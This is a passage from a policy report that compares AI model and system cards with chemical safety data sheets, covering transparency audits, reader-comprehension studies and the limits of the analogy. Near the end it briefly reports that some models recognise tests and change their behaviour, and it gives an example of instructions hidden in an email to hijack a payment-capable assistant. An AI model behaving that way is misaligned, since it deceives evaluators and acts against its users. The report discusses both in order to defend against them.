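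New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, creates similar duties starting in January 2027. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state laws up to June 2026, finds that legislatures have mostly passed bills that resemble existing industry practice. Pending bills in Congress include H.R. 8094 and H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) lists as introduced on 23 July 2026.

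A voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, may bring outside checks sooner. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

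Even when an AI company hires an outside auditor, its customers may not learn what the auditor found. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes public reporting on outside assessments as inconsistent and notes that system cards often mention the assessors only in general terms, with little about their methods.

### Model cards with missing sections

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the largest audit of model cards, examined 74,970 models on Hugging Face. Only 32,111 (43%) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90% of downloads. The data date from October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, so the audit is now mainly of historical interest.

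| Section | Filled in, all 32,111 cards | Filled in, top 100 cards by downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were most willing to describe how they had made the model and much less willing to describe how well it worked or where it failed. The audit probably overstates how complete the cards are, because its software searched for keywords and could count a single vague sentence as a section. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89% of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model for medical diagnosis, which may protect the developer without explaining how the model fails.

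About 85% of the environmental sections came from tools that write part of a model's card while building the model. Automation can therefore fill in a section, at least when the tool can measure the figure itself.

Liang's team also wrote cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes, and downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. The effort of writing is therefore unlikely to be the main reason sections are left empty. But testing a model to find its limits takes far longer, and a developer who skipped the tests has little to put in those sections.

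A model card can also contain the right information but put it where readers wouldn't look for it. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names in 100 model cards. Advice on using the model appeared under 97 names, evaluation under 52 and the licence under eight. Chemical suppliers, by contrast, must use standard section headings in their safety data sheets.

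### Why scores for the same company differ

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, rates companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators covering how a model is made, the model itself and its use after release. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, which averaged 40.69 out of 100.

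| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed the least about their training data, their computing power, and how people use their models and with what effects. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported. A model trained on the test questions can score well without having the ability the test is supposed to measure.

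The average was 58 in 2024, but companies changed less than the fall suggests. The researchers replaced many indicators and made several others stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* page. They also added companies that had not taken part before. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs disclosed its computing and energy use in 2024 and then stopped. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model, and Google was late with the model card for Gemini 2.5, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*.

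Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored well above those that sell to consumers. This fits Fung, Graham and Weil's theory that disclosure works when buyers use it in their decisions, since business customers are more likely to ask for documents before signing a contract. IBM and its nearest rivals may also just care more about transparency. Wan and colleagues found that the effort a company put into its report considerably affected its score.

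The *AI Transparency Atlas*, published in the same month, rated xAI very differently, at about 80%. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to judge whether public documents covered each topic in detail, superficially or not at all. They gave 45% of the marks for safety tests and severe risks and only 15% for data. A third of the Stanford indicators concern the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. A company that publishes safety tests but says little about its training data will therefore score much better on the Atlas scale than on the Stanford one.

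So a regulator can't require an AI document to be "complete" without first listing what belongs in it. Both scores also measure only whether information is there, so neither would detect a false statement, unlike the audits that checked chemical sheets against reference works.

Mamirov and colleagues also added up the marks that 50 models lost on each topic. Deception, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and child safety were each worth four marks per model, or 200 across all 50. The models lost 148 marks (74%) on deception, 124 (62%) on hallucinations and 116 (58%) on child safety. Some of the 50 were image models, for which a topic such as deception may matter less.

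### Audits from 2026

*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) audited how tests are reported in system cards, reports by outside evaluators and papers that introduce new tests. Across all three kinds of document, 39% broke scores down by category, and only 13% said how much effort the testers had put into getting the model's best performance. Readers need to know that effort to judge a hazard, because a model that fails a dangerous task in one attempt may succeed if given a hundred.

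System cards disclosed the least about method. The paper attributes this to a lack of space rather than secrecy, because one card has to cover dozens of tests. The explanation is plausible for the main text, but a developer could put the details in an appendix or a data file.

*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit, covering about 102,000 test results for 5,816 models. It found that 96.5% of the results lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. Where a developer and an outside party both reported on a model, the outside parties provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers provided none. The audit relies on a shared database, so some developers may have published settings that are not in it.

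For 98.2% of the model-test pairs in the audit, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their figures differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. An employer who reads a score in a system card therefore usually can't check it against another source, and the score might well change if someone else ran the test.

*ES-Trace* (2026) examined 26 model cards for 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, such as how the developer obtained its data and treated the people who worked on it. The cards disclosed most about five aspects of model and data governance and largely neglected six others, mostly social and labour matters. Cards from the same family of models had similar gaps, perhaps because developers reuse text between releases.

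These audits cover test methods and sourcing, and no audit from 2026 appears to have scored whole system cards for completeness. The Summer 2026 AI Safety Index used model cards as part of its evidence but graded nine companies on their safety practices, not their documents. None scored above a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*.

### A system card beside a data sheet

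Anthropic published the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model on 7 April 2026. Like the cards for GPT-5 and other leading models, it differs from a chemical safety data sheet in almost every respect that affects how quickly a reader can find a hazard.

| | Chemical data sheet | System card for a leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Usually several pages, sometimes 15 or more | From dozens of pages to well over 100 |
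| Headings and order | 16, fixed by law | The developer's choice |
| Description of hazards | Standard statements tied to published criteria | Free text, charts and test scores |
| Missing information | The supplier must say that it is missing | The developer may leave the topic out |
| New information | The supplier must update the sheet | Mostly the developer's choice |

Researchers can learn far more about a model's behaviour from a long system card than a toxicologist can learn about a solvent from section 11 of its safety data sheet, but the length makes it harder to find the answer to one practical question. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) used the Mythos model's score on an index of general capability to check whether the model had crossed a proposed safety limit. The analysis was in subsection 2.3.6 of the system card, and the score of 161 had to be extracted from the PDF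 with some imprecision. Anthropic had also calculated the score from its own choice of tests, so it wasn't comparable with the public index of the same name.

No published rule converts 161 into a warning the way the GHS criteria convert a lethal dose into one, so a reader who finds the number must already know what it implies.

Order and emphasis also vary between developers. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five leading models from 2025. OpenAI gave the most space to safety tests, including tests of deception and flattery. Anthropic went into most detail on the risks of letting a model act on its own, while Meta emphasised environmental impact and community governance. An employer choosing between these models might find a long chapter on deception in one document and nothing in another. The employer could not tell whether the second developer had tested for deception and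 found no problem, or had never tested for it.

*Benchmark Contamination* proposes a record for AI tests in which the developer can enter "unknown" or "not controlled" for each possible flaw, which is close to the chemical rule on missing information. Such an entry takes the developer very little effort, and the employer can use it to see what to ask about before buying.

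## Studies of people reading AI documentation

Researchers have checked tens of thousands of AI documents for missing sections, but they have seldom tested whether readers understand the documents. The main overview, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), covers 37 proposed formats and 21 studies with evidence on how documentation works in practice, although its table of publications lists only 20 such studies. Of those 20, eleven studied AI practitioners in a research setting, six looked at practice inside organisations, and three examined documents without involving readers.

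The review groups the studies by setting, so it doesn't count how many tested comprehension and how many asked for opinions. Its descriptions suggest that only one study clearly tested whether readers understood a document. Most of the others collected practitioners' views or examined how people write documents.

A 2021 experiment by Boyd tested whether documentation changes what people notice. Boyd gave 23 practitioners a dataset and a description of its planned use, and gave some of them a datasheet as well. Those with the datasheet were more likely to raise ethical problems unprompted. The others often recognised such problems when Boyd pressed them, and both groups had trouble planning what to do about them. The sample was small, so the results are only suggestive, but the datasheet seems to have worked mainly as a reminder to consider ethical problems.

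The review also found that practitioners often skim a document and then ask a colleague, much as chromium platers learned from workmates. A company that buys an AI model usually can't ask the people who built it, so it depends more on the document.

### Model cards shown to non-experts

In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) checked whether 20 analysts understood a standard model card. The analysts used AI models at work but had not studied machine learning, statistics or computer science. The card described a model that labels sentences as positive or negative in tone.

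Eight of the 20 could not correctly say what the model did. Four took it for a general text classifier, two thought the language model it was built on did the same job, one mistook the training dataset for the model, and one gave no answer. Three of those who answered correctly were not confident. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the share who failed runs from about 22% to 61%. But the question was much easier than the target-organ questions that chemical workers struggled with.

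Readers also misunderstood familiar words. One analyst read "bias" as a technical term for a statistical fault and didn't connect it with discrimination. This kind of mistake is harder for readers to notice than not knowing a word such as "sensitisation" on a chemical safety data sheet.

Crisan's team also demonstrated an interactive card, which let the analysts type in their own sentences and see how the model labelled them. Eighteen found it easier to read and understand than the standard card, although four complained of too much information. The comparison favours the interactive card because everyone saw it second, after the standard card had introduced them to the model. Some of the improvement also came from plainer language, highlighting and warnings, which a developer could add to a standard card.

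*Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card* (Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues, 2023) tested a short and a long model card on non-experts. According to a summary in *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025), readers found the long card harder to understand, but the short one made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy. If that result holds, developers who want people to trust their AI have a reason to write longer cards, even though readers find them harder to understand.

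A certification label avoids the problem of length, because readers only need to know that somebody has audited the system. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 about such labels, and considered the labels promising. But the study examined attitudes and trust. A label can't help a worker recognise a mistake, and trust in it is only justified if the audit was good.

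For *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues later interviewed practitioners about labels that also show measurements of the system. Some worried that the technical figures would overwhelm or bore end users. The practitioners disagreed about whether developers should certify their own systems.

Policymakers are another group of non-experts. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, a paper for the Aspen Institute, a US think tank, Brooks, Huang and Mace write that model cards "may be largely inscrutable for laypeople". Their example is Meta's card for Llama 3.1, which calls the model "an auto-regressive language model that uses an optimized transformer architecture". They propose a plainer version explaining that the model uses relationships between pieces of text to predict the next words.

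The complaint is fair, but Brooks and colleagues did not test either version on policymakers. Their rewrite also mostly explains how the model works, so a reader could understand all of it without learning what the model gets wrong. Their second example is closer to a missing hazard warning. Researchers found child sexual abuse material in a dataset used to train a popular image model, but the model's card warned only of "strongly discomforting and disturbing content", which is in plain words but too vague to identify the hazard.

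### Tests of risk reports and one-page cards

By 2025 researchers were giving readers a task and scoring the result. For *RiskRAG*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) built software that drafts the risk section of a model card from other cards and from reports of real incidents. They had found that only 14% of 450,000 model cards mentioned risks, and 96% of those contained text copied from other cards.

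In the first of two studies, 50 developers read a RiskRAG report on one model and the original risk section for another. After reading the first document, they wrote to an imaginary manager asking to use the model in hiring. The developers preferred RiskRAG by 74% to 26% and rated it 4.08 out of 5 for clear advice on reducing risks, versus 3.08 for the original. They did not find RiskRAG significantly easier to understand than the original.

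The second study involved 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals, who chose between two models for describing photographs or subtitling broadcasts. They first chose from short descriptions. They then read about a real incident, such as software labelling a Black couple as "gorillas", and a risk report on each model, after which they could change their choice. Three of the researchers scored the participants' written explanations for risks, safeguards and quality of argument.

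Developers and designers explained their choices significantly better after reading the RiskRAG reports. Rao and colleagues also included media professionals because they are the main users of such software. Their improvement was not statistically significant, although 70% of them preferred RiskRAG, a higher share than in either of the other groups. With a group of only 37, the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Still, as in the chemical studies, readers' preferences were a poor guide to how much a document helped them.

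The study can't show whether anyone made a better decision, because the researchers chose pairs of models with no right answer. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading the reports. Rao and colleagues interpret this as greater caution, which is plausible, but the drop was not significantly larger with RiskRAG than with the original cards.

Bogucka and colleagues ran a larger test with 235 Americans, comparing their one-page card with a full impact assessment report that had similar content. The card summarises an AI system's purpose, benefits, risks, safeguards and data. The two systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. Participants used the card for one and the report for the other, and each time wrote an email for or against the system. Two of the researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without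 knowing which document the writer had used.

| Readers | Score with report | Score with card | Time with report | Time with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| 65 compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| 105 members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

The gain for the public is about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large, and the blind scoring makes it more credible. This is the best evidence so far that a short AI document works better than a long one. But the scorers rewarded specific emails that covered several topics, and the card lists those topics in separate boxes, so someone could copy a risk into an email without understanding it. Even with the card, members of the public scored slightly below the middle of the scale.

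The researchers also dropped the icons for types of data from an early version of the card. Icons worked for simple systems but were hard to design for complex data and could clutter a small card.

### Clinicians and patients

Recent research comes closest to studying workers who use an AI system in a set of interviews in Dutch hospitals. In *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels and colleagues (2026) showed eight clinicians and eight AI experts three documents about the same medical model: a model card, a checklist for academic papers, and Model Facts, a short format designed for clinicians. Participants liked the model card least and the first page of Model Facts most. They always saw the documents in the same order, which may have affected their preferences.

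Clinicians in a study by Mingels and colleagues wanted to know which patients the developer had trained the model on, so they could judge whether it suited their own patient. They had more trouble with performance measures. One clinician could work out what the figures meant but not whether they were good. Mingels and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers did not understand the performance table in Model Facts, so a format written for clinicians isn't necessarily clear to them.

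They also describe a case in which users ignored a model's limits. A Dutch tool was designed to estimate the risk of breast cancer returning after treatment, but other researchers used it to help choose the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. A line in the documentation about unsuitable uses might have prevented this, but participants expected clinicians to skip or forget disclaimers. Some of the AI experts wanted the software to block such uses. Clinicians were divided, partly because a fixed age limit, for example, would exclude a fit 72-year-old whom the tool might suit.

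In a larger experiment, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 American patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat (*Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*). Participants agreed that the label was easy to understand in 84.2% of ratings, but the researchers did not test whether they had understood it. Of the participants, 78% had at least a bachelor's degree.

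Participants' choices between devices suggest that some got less from the labels than others. People with good health literacy were 21.4 percentage points more likely to accept a device with high accuracy than one with low accuracy, while for people with poor health literacy the difference was only 7.7 points. It seems more likely that many in the second group could not interpret the figures than that they cared less about accuracy.

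People were 19.3 percentage points more likely to trust the device when told that a regulator had approved it. Whether the company looked for safety problems in advance or only reacted to them made no detectable difference. Regulators should therefore test whether an approval mark on an AI hazard sheet distracts readers from the hazards.

### How the evidence compares with the chemical tests

| Study | Readers | Did researchers check answers? | What readers did |
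|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips, chemical sheets | 160 workers | Yes, ten questions | Answered questions |
| Kwon and colleagues, chemical sheets | 80 laboratory staff | Yes, correct emergency response | Responded to an imagined emergency |
| Crisan and colleagues | 20 analysts | Only on what the model does | Explored the card aloud |
| Rao and colleagues, second study | 115 developers, designers and media professionals | Partly, by scoring explanations | Chose a model, with no right answer |
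| Bogucka and colleagues | 235 developers, compliance experts and members of the public | Partly, by scoring emails | Argued for or against a system |
| Zhu and colleagues | 340 patients | No | Chose between imaginary devices |
| Mingels and colleagues | 16 clinicians and AI experts | No | Gave opinions |

The AI studies have used larger samples than most of the chemical ones, and Bogucka's also used blind scoring. However, most readers were professionals or people who volunteer for online surveys, and no published study appears to have tested nurses, warehouse staff or other workers whose employer had told them to use an AI system. None of the studies measured anything that can be compared with the two thirds that chemical workers typically score.

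Evidence of what people do outside a study is even scarcer. Liang and colleagues saw downloads rise after they added model cards, but the rise was statistically significant only in the second of two batches. The first batch overlapped with Thanksgiving, which may have hidden an effect. More downloads show that a card can make a model more attractive, but not that people used the model more safely. A card that described serious limits well might even reduce downloads.

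### Testing whether workers catch an AI system's mistakes

Gilbert, Adler and colleagues have called for user testing of model cards and labels for health AI. The most useful test would give workers a system's documentation and then score them on whether they know what the system gets wrong and when they should override it.

Before a hospital introduces software that warns nurses when a patient is likely to get worse, researchers could randomly give each nurse the developer's existing document, a draft hazard sheet or no document. The sample should include night staff, agency nurses and people who speak English as a second language, because testing only volunteers who read well would inflate the comprehension scores.

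The first part would be an open-book test like those for chemicals. Nurses would answer in their own words:

- what the software is for, and which patients the developer did not test it on
- which mistakes it makes most often
- what they should do when they disagree with it
- something the document doesn't cover, for which the right answer is "it doesn't say"

The nurses would then put the document aside and work through recorded cases with the software's output beside each one. They could reopen the document at any time. In some cases the output would be wrong. Because the output is recorded, every nurse would see the same mistakes, even if the live system gives varying answers. The researchers would note who reopened the document and who overrode the software.

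Nurses can be scored by the percentage of wrong AI outputs they override minus the percentage of correct ones they override. This is fairer than counting only the mistakes they catch, because a nurse who overrides everything will catch every mistake. A nurse who overrides 80% of the wrong outputs and 60% of the correct ones scores 20. One who overrides 70% of the wrong outputs and 10% of the correct ones scores 60, despite catching fewer mistakes.

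A study comparing nurses with and without the hazard sheet should include some mistakes that the sheet describes and some that it doesn't. Experts told Crisan's team they worried that listing ethical concerns could give users a false sense of security. That worry would be justified if nurses with the sheet caught more of the listed mistakes than nurses without it, but fewer of the unlisted ones.

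A similar problem has appeared with explanations of individual AI recommendations. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, doctors and lay people judged skin images with help from AI, and explanations sometimes did more harm than good, according to Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). The explanations included heat maps, similar images and plain-language text (HospiMedica, *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*). A hazard sheet is a different kind of document, but it could also make people trust a system too much, so a test of hazard sheets needs a comparison group that gets no document.

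The trial would not have to be large. If nurses' scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, 44 nurses in each of three groups would give an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between two groups. That is 132 nurses in all, fewer than Phillips tested. Detecting a 10-point difference would take about 98 per group.

Choosing how many mistakes to include is harder. If the software is wrong in 5% of real cases, a set of 200 cases would contain only ten mistakes. A higher error rate would allow a shorter test, but nurses would soon become more suspicious than they are at work. One solution is to use a shorter set with a higher error rate for the main comparison and give a smaller group of nurses a realistic set.

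Researchers would also need two answer keys, one based on the document, as in the chemical tests, and one based on an independent test of the software on cases with known outcomes. A nurse who scores well on the first but still misses the software's mistakes may have understood a document that is wrong or leaves out what she needs. Both keys would apply only to the version tested, so researchers should repeat at least part of the trial after a major update, with some nurses who have read the new document and some who remember only the old one.

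## Where AI systems resemble chemicals and where they do not

Workers can only learn from an AI hazard sheet if the developer has reliable information to put on it. Chemical suppliers get much of this information by classifying a chemical's hazards. They can print "Toxic if swallowed" before selling a drum because the chemical's capacity to poison people doesn't depend on who buys it. It is less clear that AI systems have hazards of this kind, which a developer could classify and state in advance.

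### Who has made the comparison

In *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation of AI?* (2020), the data specialist Leigh Dodds applied the EU's REACH regulation and its principle of "no data, no market" to AI as a thought experiment. Companies would register AI systems for well-defined uses, such as facial recognition, test them by agreed protocols, and share the data and the costs.

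REACH encourages companies that register the same substance to share their test results, partly to reduce animal testing. This works because one company's toluene is much the same as another's. Two facial recognition systems can differ in almost everything, so a regulator can learn little about one from a test of the other. Dodds acknowledged that the approach suits uses with similar data requirements, and that there may be few such uses.

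Chris Roberts of the Canadian Labour Congress, a union federation, told a parliamentary committee that workers have a right to know when potentially hazardous chemicals enter the workplace, and suggested thinking of AI "analogously" (openparliament.ca). Under this approach, workers would hear about a disruptive system in advance, ask questions, be consulted and have a right to retrain.

Roberts also endorsed the view that AI has "no intrinsic implications for the quality of work and employment", according to the House of Commons of Canada's *HUMA Committee Meeting* (2023). That view fits poorly with the chemical model, because the United Nations bases GHS classification mainly on a chemical's intrinsic properties. But an employer can announce a new AI system and consult the staff without anyone having classified it. Roberts's proposal therefore works as a duty on employers, though it does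 not settle what a developer could be required to state.

The most developed version is "algorithmic hygiene", which Sadowski (2025), in *You vs. the Robot Factory*, proposed as an AI counterpart to industrial hygiene. NIOSH, the US government's workplace safety research institute, funded the work, and its director helped to write a summary, *Practical Strategies to Manage AI Hazards in the Workplace* (2025). Sadowski proposes five principles:

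- "Trained algorithm" is a clearer term than "artificial intelligence".
- Safety staff should distinguish the algorithm from the machine that contains it.
- Software alters the risk from physical, chemical and biological hazards but cannot directly create new ones. It can directly create psychosocial hazards, which arise when changes in how people work cause stress.
- Safety staff can use their usual measurements even if they don't understand the algorithm.
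- Employers can make some safety improvements by redesigning the work, but only developers can make others.

Sadowski drew these principles from an informal literature review and conversations with specialists, and offers them as a starting point. The precedent is nanotechnology, where researchers made progress by recognising that nanomaterials are still chemicals and extending existing methods to them. It is less encouraging for hazard sheets, because nanomaterial sheets did poorly in Hodson's audit.

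### Does software create only psychosocial hazards?

Sadowski's examples support the third principle. A self-driving forklift can hit someone, but so can a forklift with a driver. A faulty ventilation algorithm can let fumes spread through a building, but the fumes come from chemicals that were already there.

Work pace is a harder case. The Institute for Work & Health's *How to make AI healthier and safer for workers* (2026) warns that a system that runs faster than people can manage may cause physical strain as well as mental fatigue. An OECD economist told the Canadian committee that most surveyed workers who used AI said it had increased their pace, although they were overwhelmingly positive about its effect on health and safety. How often someone lifts is a large part of what injures a back, so software that speeds up lifting in a warehouse can add to the danger even if, as Sadowski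 could reply, the boxes were already heavy.

Sadowski's principle is harder still to apply to software that designs molecules. *MolSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated molecules, sorts 68 GHS hazard statements into five levels of danger. If such software proposes a toxic molecule that no one has made before, the hazard was not already in the building. The principle still holds only because a chemist has to make the molecule, so the software has not created the hazard "directly".

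Other harms are neither physical nor psychosocial. Recruitment software that wrongly rejects an applicant harms them even if they never find out and feel no stress. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also counts violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to property. Sadowski was writing about workers' health and could reasonably leave these harms out, but an AI hazard sheet would need to cover them.

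The principle therefore helps identify physical hazards but is a poor guide to what a developer should disclose. Chemical classification also covers indirect hazards. For example, the GHS includes substances that give off flammable gas when they touch water, even though it is the gas that burns. Similarly, a developer who doesn't know which vehicles a customer owns could still state that a system can drive vehicles.

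Sadowski says software does create psychosocial hazards directly, but these are among the hardest hazards for a developer to state in advance. The same scheduling program could reduce stress in one warehouse and increase it in another, depending on the targets managers set.

### A product that changes under the same name

Sodium hydroxide bought in March is the same substance as sodium hydroxide bought in June, but a developer may replace the model inside an AI product between those dates without changing the product's name. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, an essay that largely favours the comparison with chemicals, concedes that minor tweaks can meaningfully change a model's safety.

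Chemical suppliers change their recipes, just as AI developers change their models, but suppliers can often calculate whether a change puts the product in a different hazard category. Developers have no formula for predicting what a week of extra training will do to a model, so they have to test it again.

The best reply is to classify a numbered version instead of a product name. If the developer changes the model, a regulator could treat the classification as expired until the developer repeats the tests. This would not work for a system that keeps learning at each customer's site, because the customers would soon have different versions. The Institute for Work & Health says monitoring is especially important for such systems. But a developer knows whether a system will keep learning after delivery, and could report that fact using a fixed class.

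### Tests without a common unit

Anyone who reads that a chemical has an oral LD50 of 200 mg/kg in rats can look up its toxicity category. AI evaluations, the tests that developers run on their models, have no comparable unit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the metrics as immature and fragmented, and benchmark scores alone as unreliable predictors of behaviour in real use. It cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark scores gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

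The word "hazard" has several meanings in AI. The OECD defines it as an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to harm. *AI Hazard Management* (2023) uses it for the root causes of harm, such as systematic problems in how people build a system, after finding that standard definitions did not transfer directly to AI. Neither meaning matches the one used for chemicals, where a hazard is a harm that a product is capable of causing.

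*AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, has the closest thing to a chemical hazard class. It sorts hazardous responses into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups. The contextual group contains sexual content and specialised advice, which may be harmless in some products, so testers can leave them out. The taxonomy was not designed to assess the risk of actual harm, and GHS hazard classes don't measure risk either.

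The share of harmful responses is a natural unit for these classes. If a regulator set a limit of one in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 test responses with no failures to be 95% confident of meeting it, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. Software can generate that many responses quickly, although someone has to judge them. The difficulty is choosing the questions, because the result applies only to questions like those in the test.

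Toxicologists accept rats as a standard substitute for people when they test chemicals. A regulator could similarly adopt a standard set of questions for testing AI models. Unlike a chemical supplier, though, an AI developer could train its product on the test, so the regulator would have to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

The hazard classes can stay the same even if the questions change. The GHS criteria for health hazards are "test method neutral", so suppliers may use any scientifically sound and validated method. The latest edition includes guidance on classifying skin sensitisers without animal tests (United Nations, 2025). The history of chemical regulation also suggests that classification can begin before scientists agree on every method. The Elicitation essay recounts that US agencies in the 1970s drew very different risk estimates from the same studies, and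 that disputes about low doses continue.

A class defined by a technical proxy, such as the computing power used in training, would become less useful over time. LawAI's *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* summarises research on this "governance misspecification problem", in which a rule stops working because its proxy no longer tracks what the rule was meant to control. A class defined by the harmful behaviour itself should remain useful for longer.

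When AI controls equipment, safety staff can measure hazards in existing units. Sadowski suggests checking incident reports for a self-driving forklift and measuring the air in a building with automated ventilation. These checks don't require a new science of AI evaluation, but they produce results only after someone has installed the system.

### The same output can be harmless or harmful

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2024 essay in AI Snake Oil, *AI safety is not a model property*, makes the strongest case against classifying models. One of their examples is a phishing email, which tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may mention only an approaching project deadline and a web page with details. The danger is in the web page, which the model isn't given. To make a model refuse all phishing emails, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

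Acid burns skin whatever its owner intends, while nothing in the email's text distinguishes the harmful version from the harmless one. So a defender of hazard classes could only partly answer the objection by pointing out that acid is also harmless in one place and dangerous in another.

But Narayanan and Kapoor were writing mainly about misuse, and they think their argument applies less strongly to other failures. They accept that some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful regardless of what anyone does with it. They also think it makes sense to study models to understand the harm from relying on flawed legal or medical advice. Cullen O'Keefe's reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024), argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting where people use it.

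Another reply is to classify the system for one stated use. MIT EECS's *3 Questions* describes a proposal for AI labels, modelled on prescription drug labels, that would state the time, place and manner of intended use. A proposal written for the European Data Protection Board (2024) recommends "AI leaflets", based on the leaflets that come with medicines. Such a label might help in another of Sadowski's examples, a ventilation system trained in dry California that malfunctions in humid Florida.

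Medicines are a good model for software with a narrow purpose, such as reading chest scans. A drug regulator decides that the risk of a given dose is acceptable for a given condition, and the leaflet tells the patient about that risk. No one has set comparable limits on how much a general-purpose chatbot is used or for what purpose. In some countries, the same drug has a leaflet for patients and a safety data sheet for the hospital staff who handle it.

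According to Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), a key debate in AI policy is whether to regulate AI models or their uses. Chemical law does both, by having suppliers classify the product and employers assess how they use it. Sidhpurwala and colleagues make the same division in their Hazard-Aware System Card, writing that "Risk is all about context".

### Models that recognise a test

A chemical's properties do not change because it is being tested. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some AI models can tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) warns that this erodes trust in some test results. A model that behaved well in testing could therefore get a milder hazard classification than it deserves, even if its developer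 is honest.

The best available remedy is to make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which researchers take the openings of real conversations with earlier models, remove identifying details, have the new model write the next response, and check that response for problems. The questions come from ordinary users, so the model has fewer clues that it is being tested, and the researchers don't have to think of every possible failure.

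Replaying past conversations works least well for AI agents that use tools. If an agent reorganised someone's files, for example, researchers may have to rebuild the files as they were at the time. Past conversations also can't show what people will ask of a model that can do something new.

If an AI model gives dangerous instructions during a test, the developer knows that it can do so, but a test in which it gives none is weaker evidence that it never will. A test result is therefore a better reason to add a hazard to the sheet than to leave one off. When a test finds no hazard, the developer should report what the test covered.

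### Deliberate misuse

People misuse chemicals too, and data sheets do little to stop them. Farm workers can learn from a sheet how to store fertiliser safely, but governments use other laws to keep fertiliser from bomb makers. An AI hazard sheet would have the same limit. Rescorla (2026) considers it impractical to prevent misuse by sophisticated users, and notes that existing models can mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

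AI systems differ from chemicals in how widely useful a single ability can be. A model that can find software flaws helps both the companies that repair them and the criminals who exploit them. Listing this ability on a hazard sheet could help buyers prepare their defences, but the warning wouldn't deter criminals and might advertise the model to them.

Attacks on the user suit a hazard sheet better than misuse by the user. Rescorla also warns that attackers can craft input that makes a system do what they want. For example, an outsider might hide instructions in an email to a company whose AI assistant reads the inbox and can make payments. The company does not want to misuse the assistant, and would want to know about this danger before connecting it to a bank account.

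### What the two industries have in common

The main argument for compulsory chemical data sheets is that suppliers know more than users, and AI fits this pattern well. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) reports that many AI laboratories are not open enough about their safety measures, testing and governance. According to the AI leaflets proposal, buyers have to rely on marketing and unverified information, and may become liable for a product's faults.

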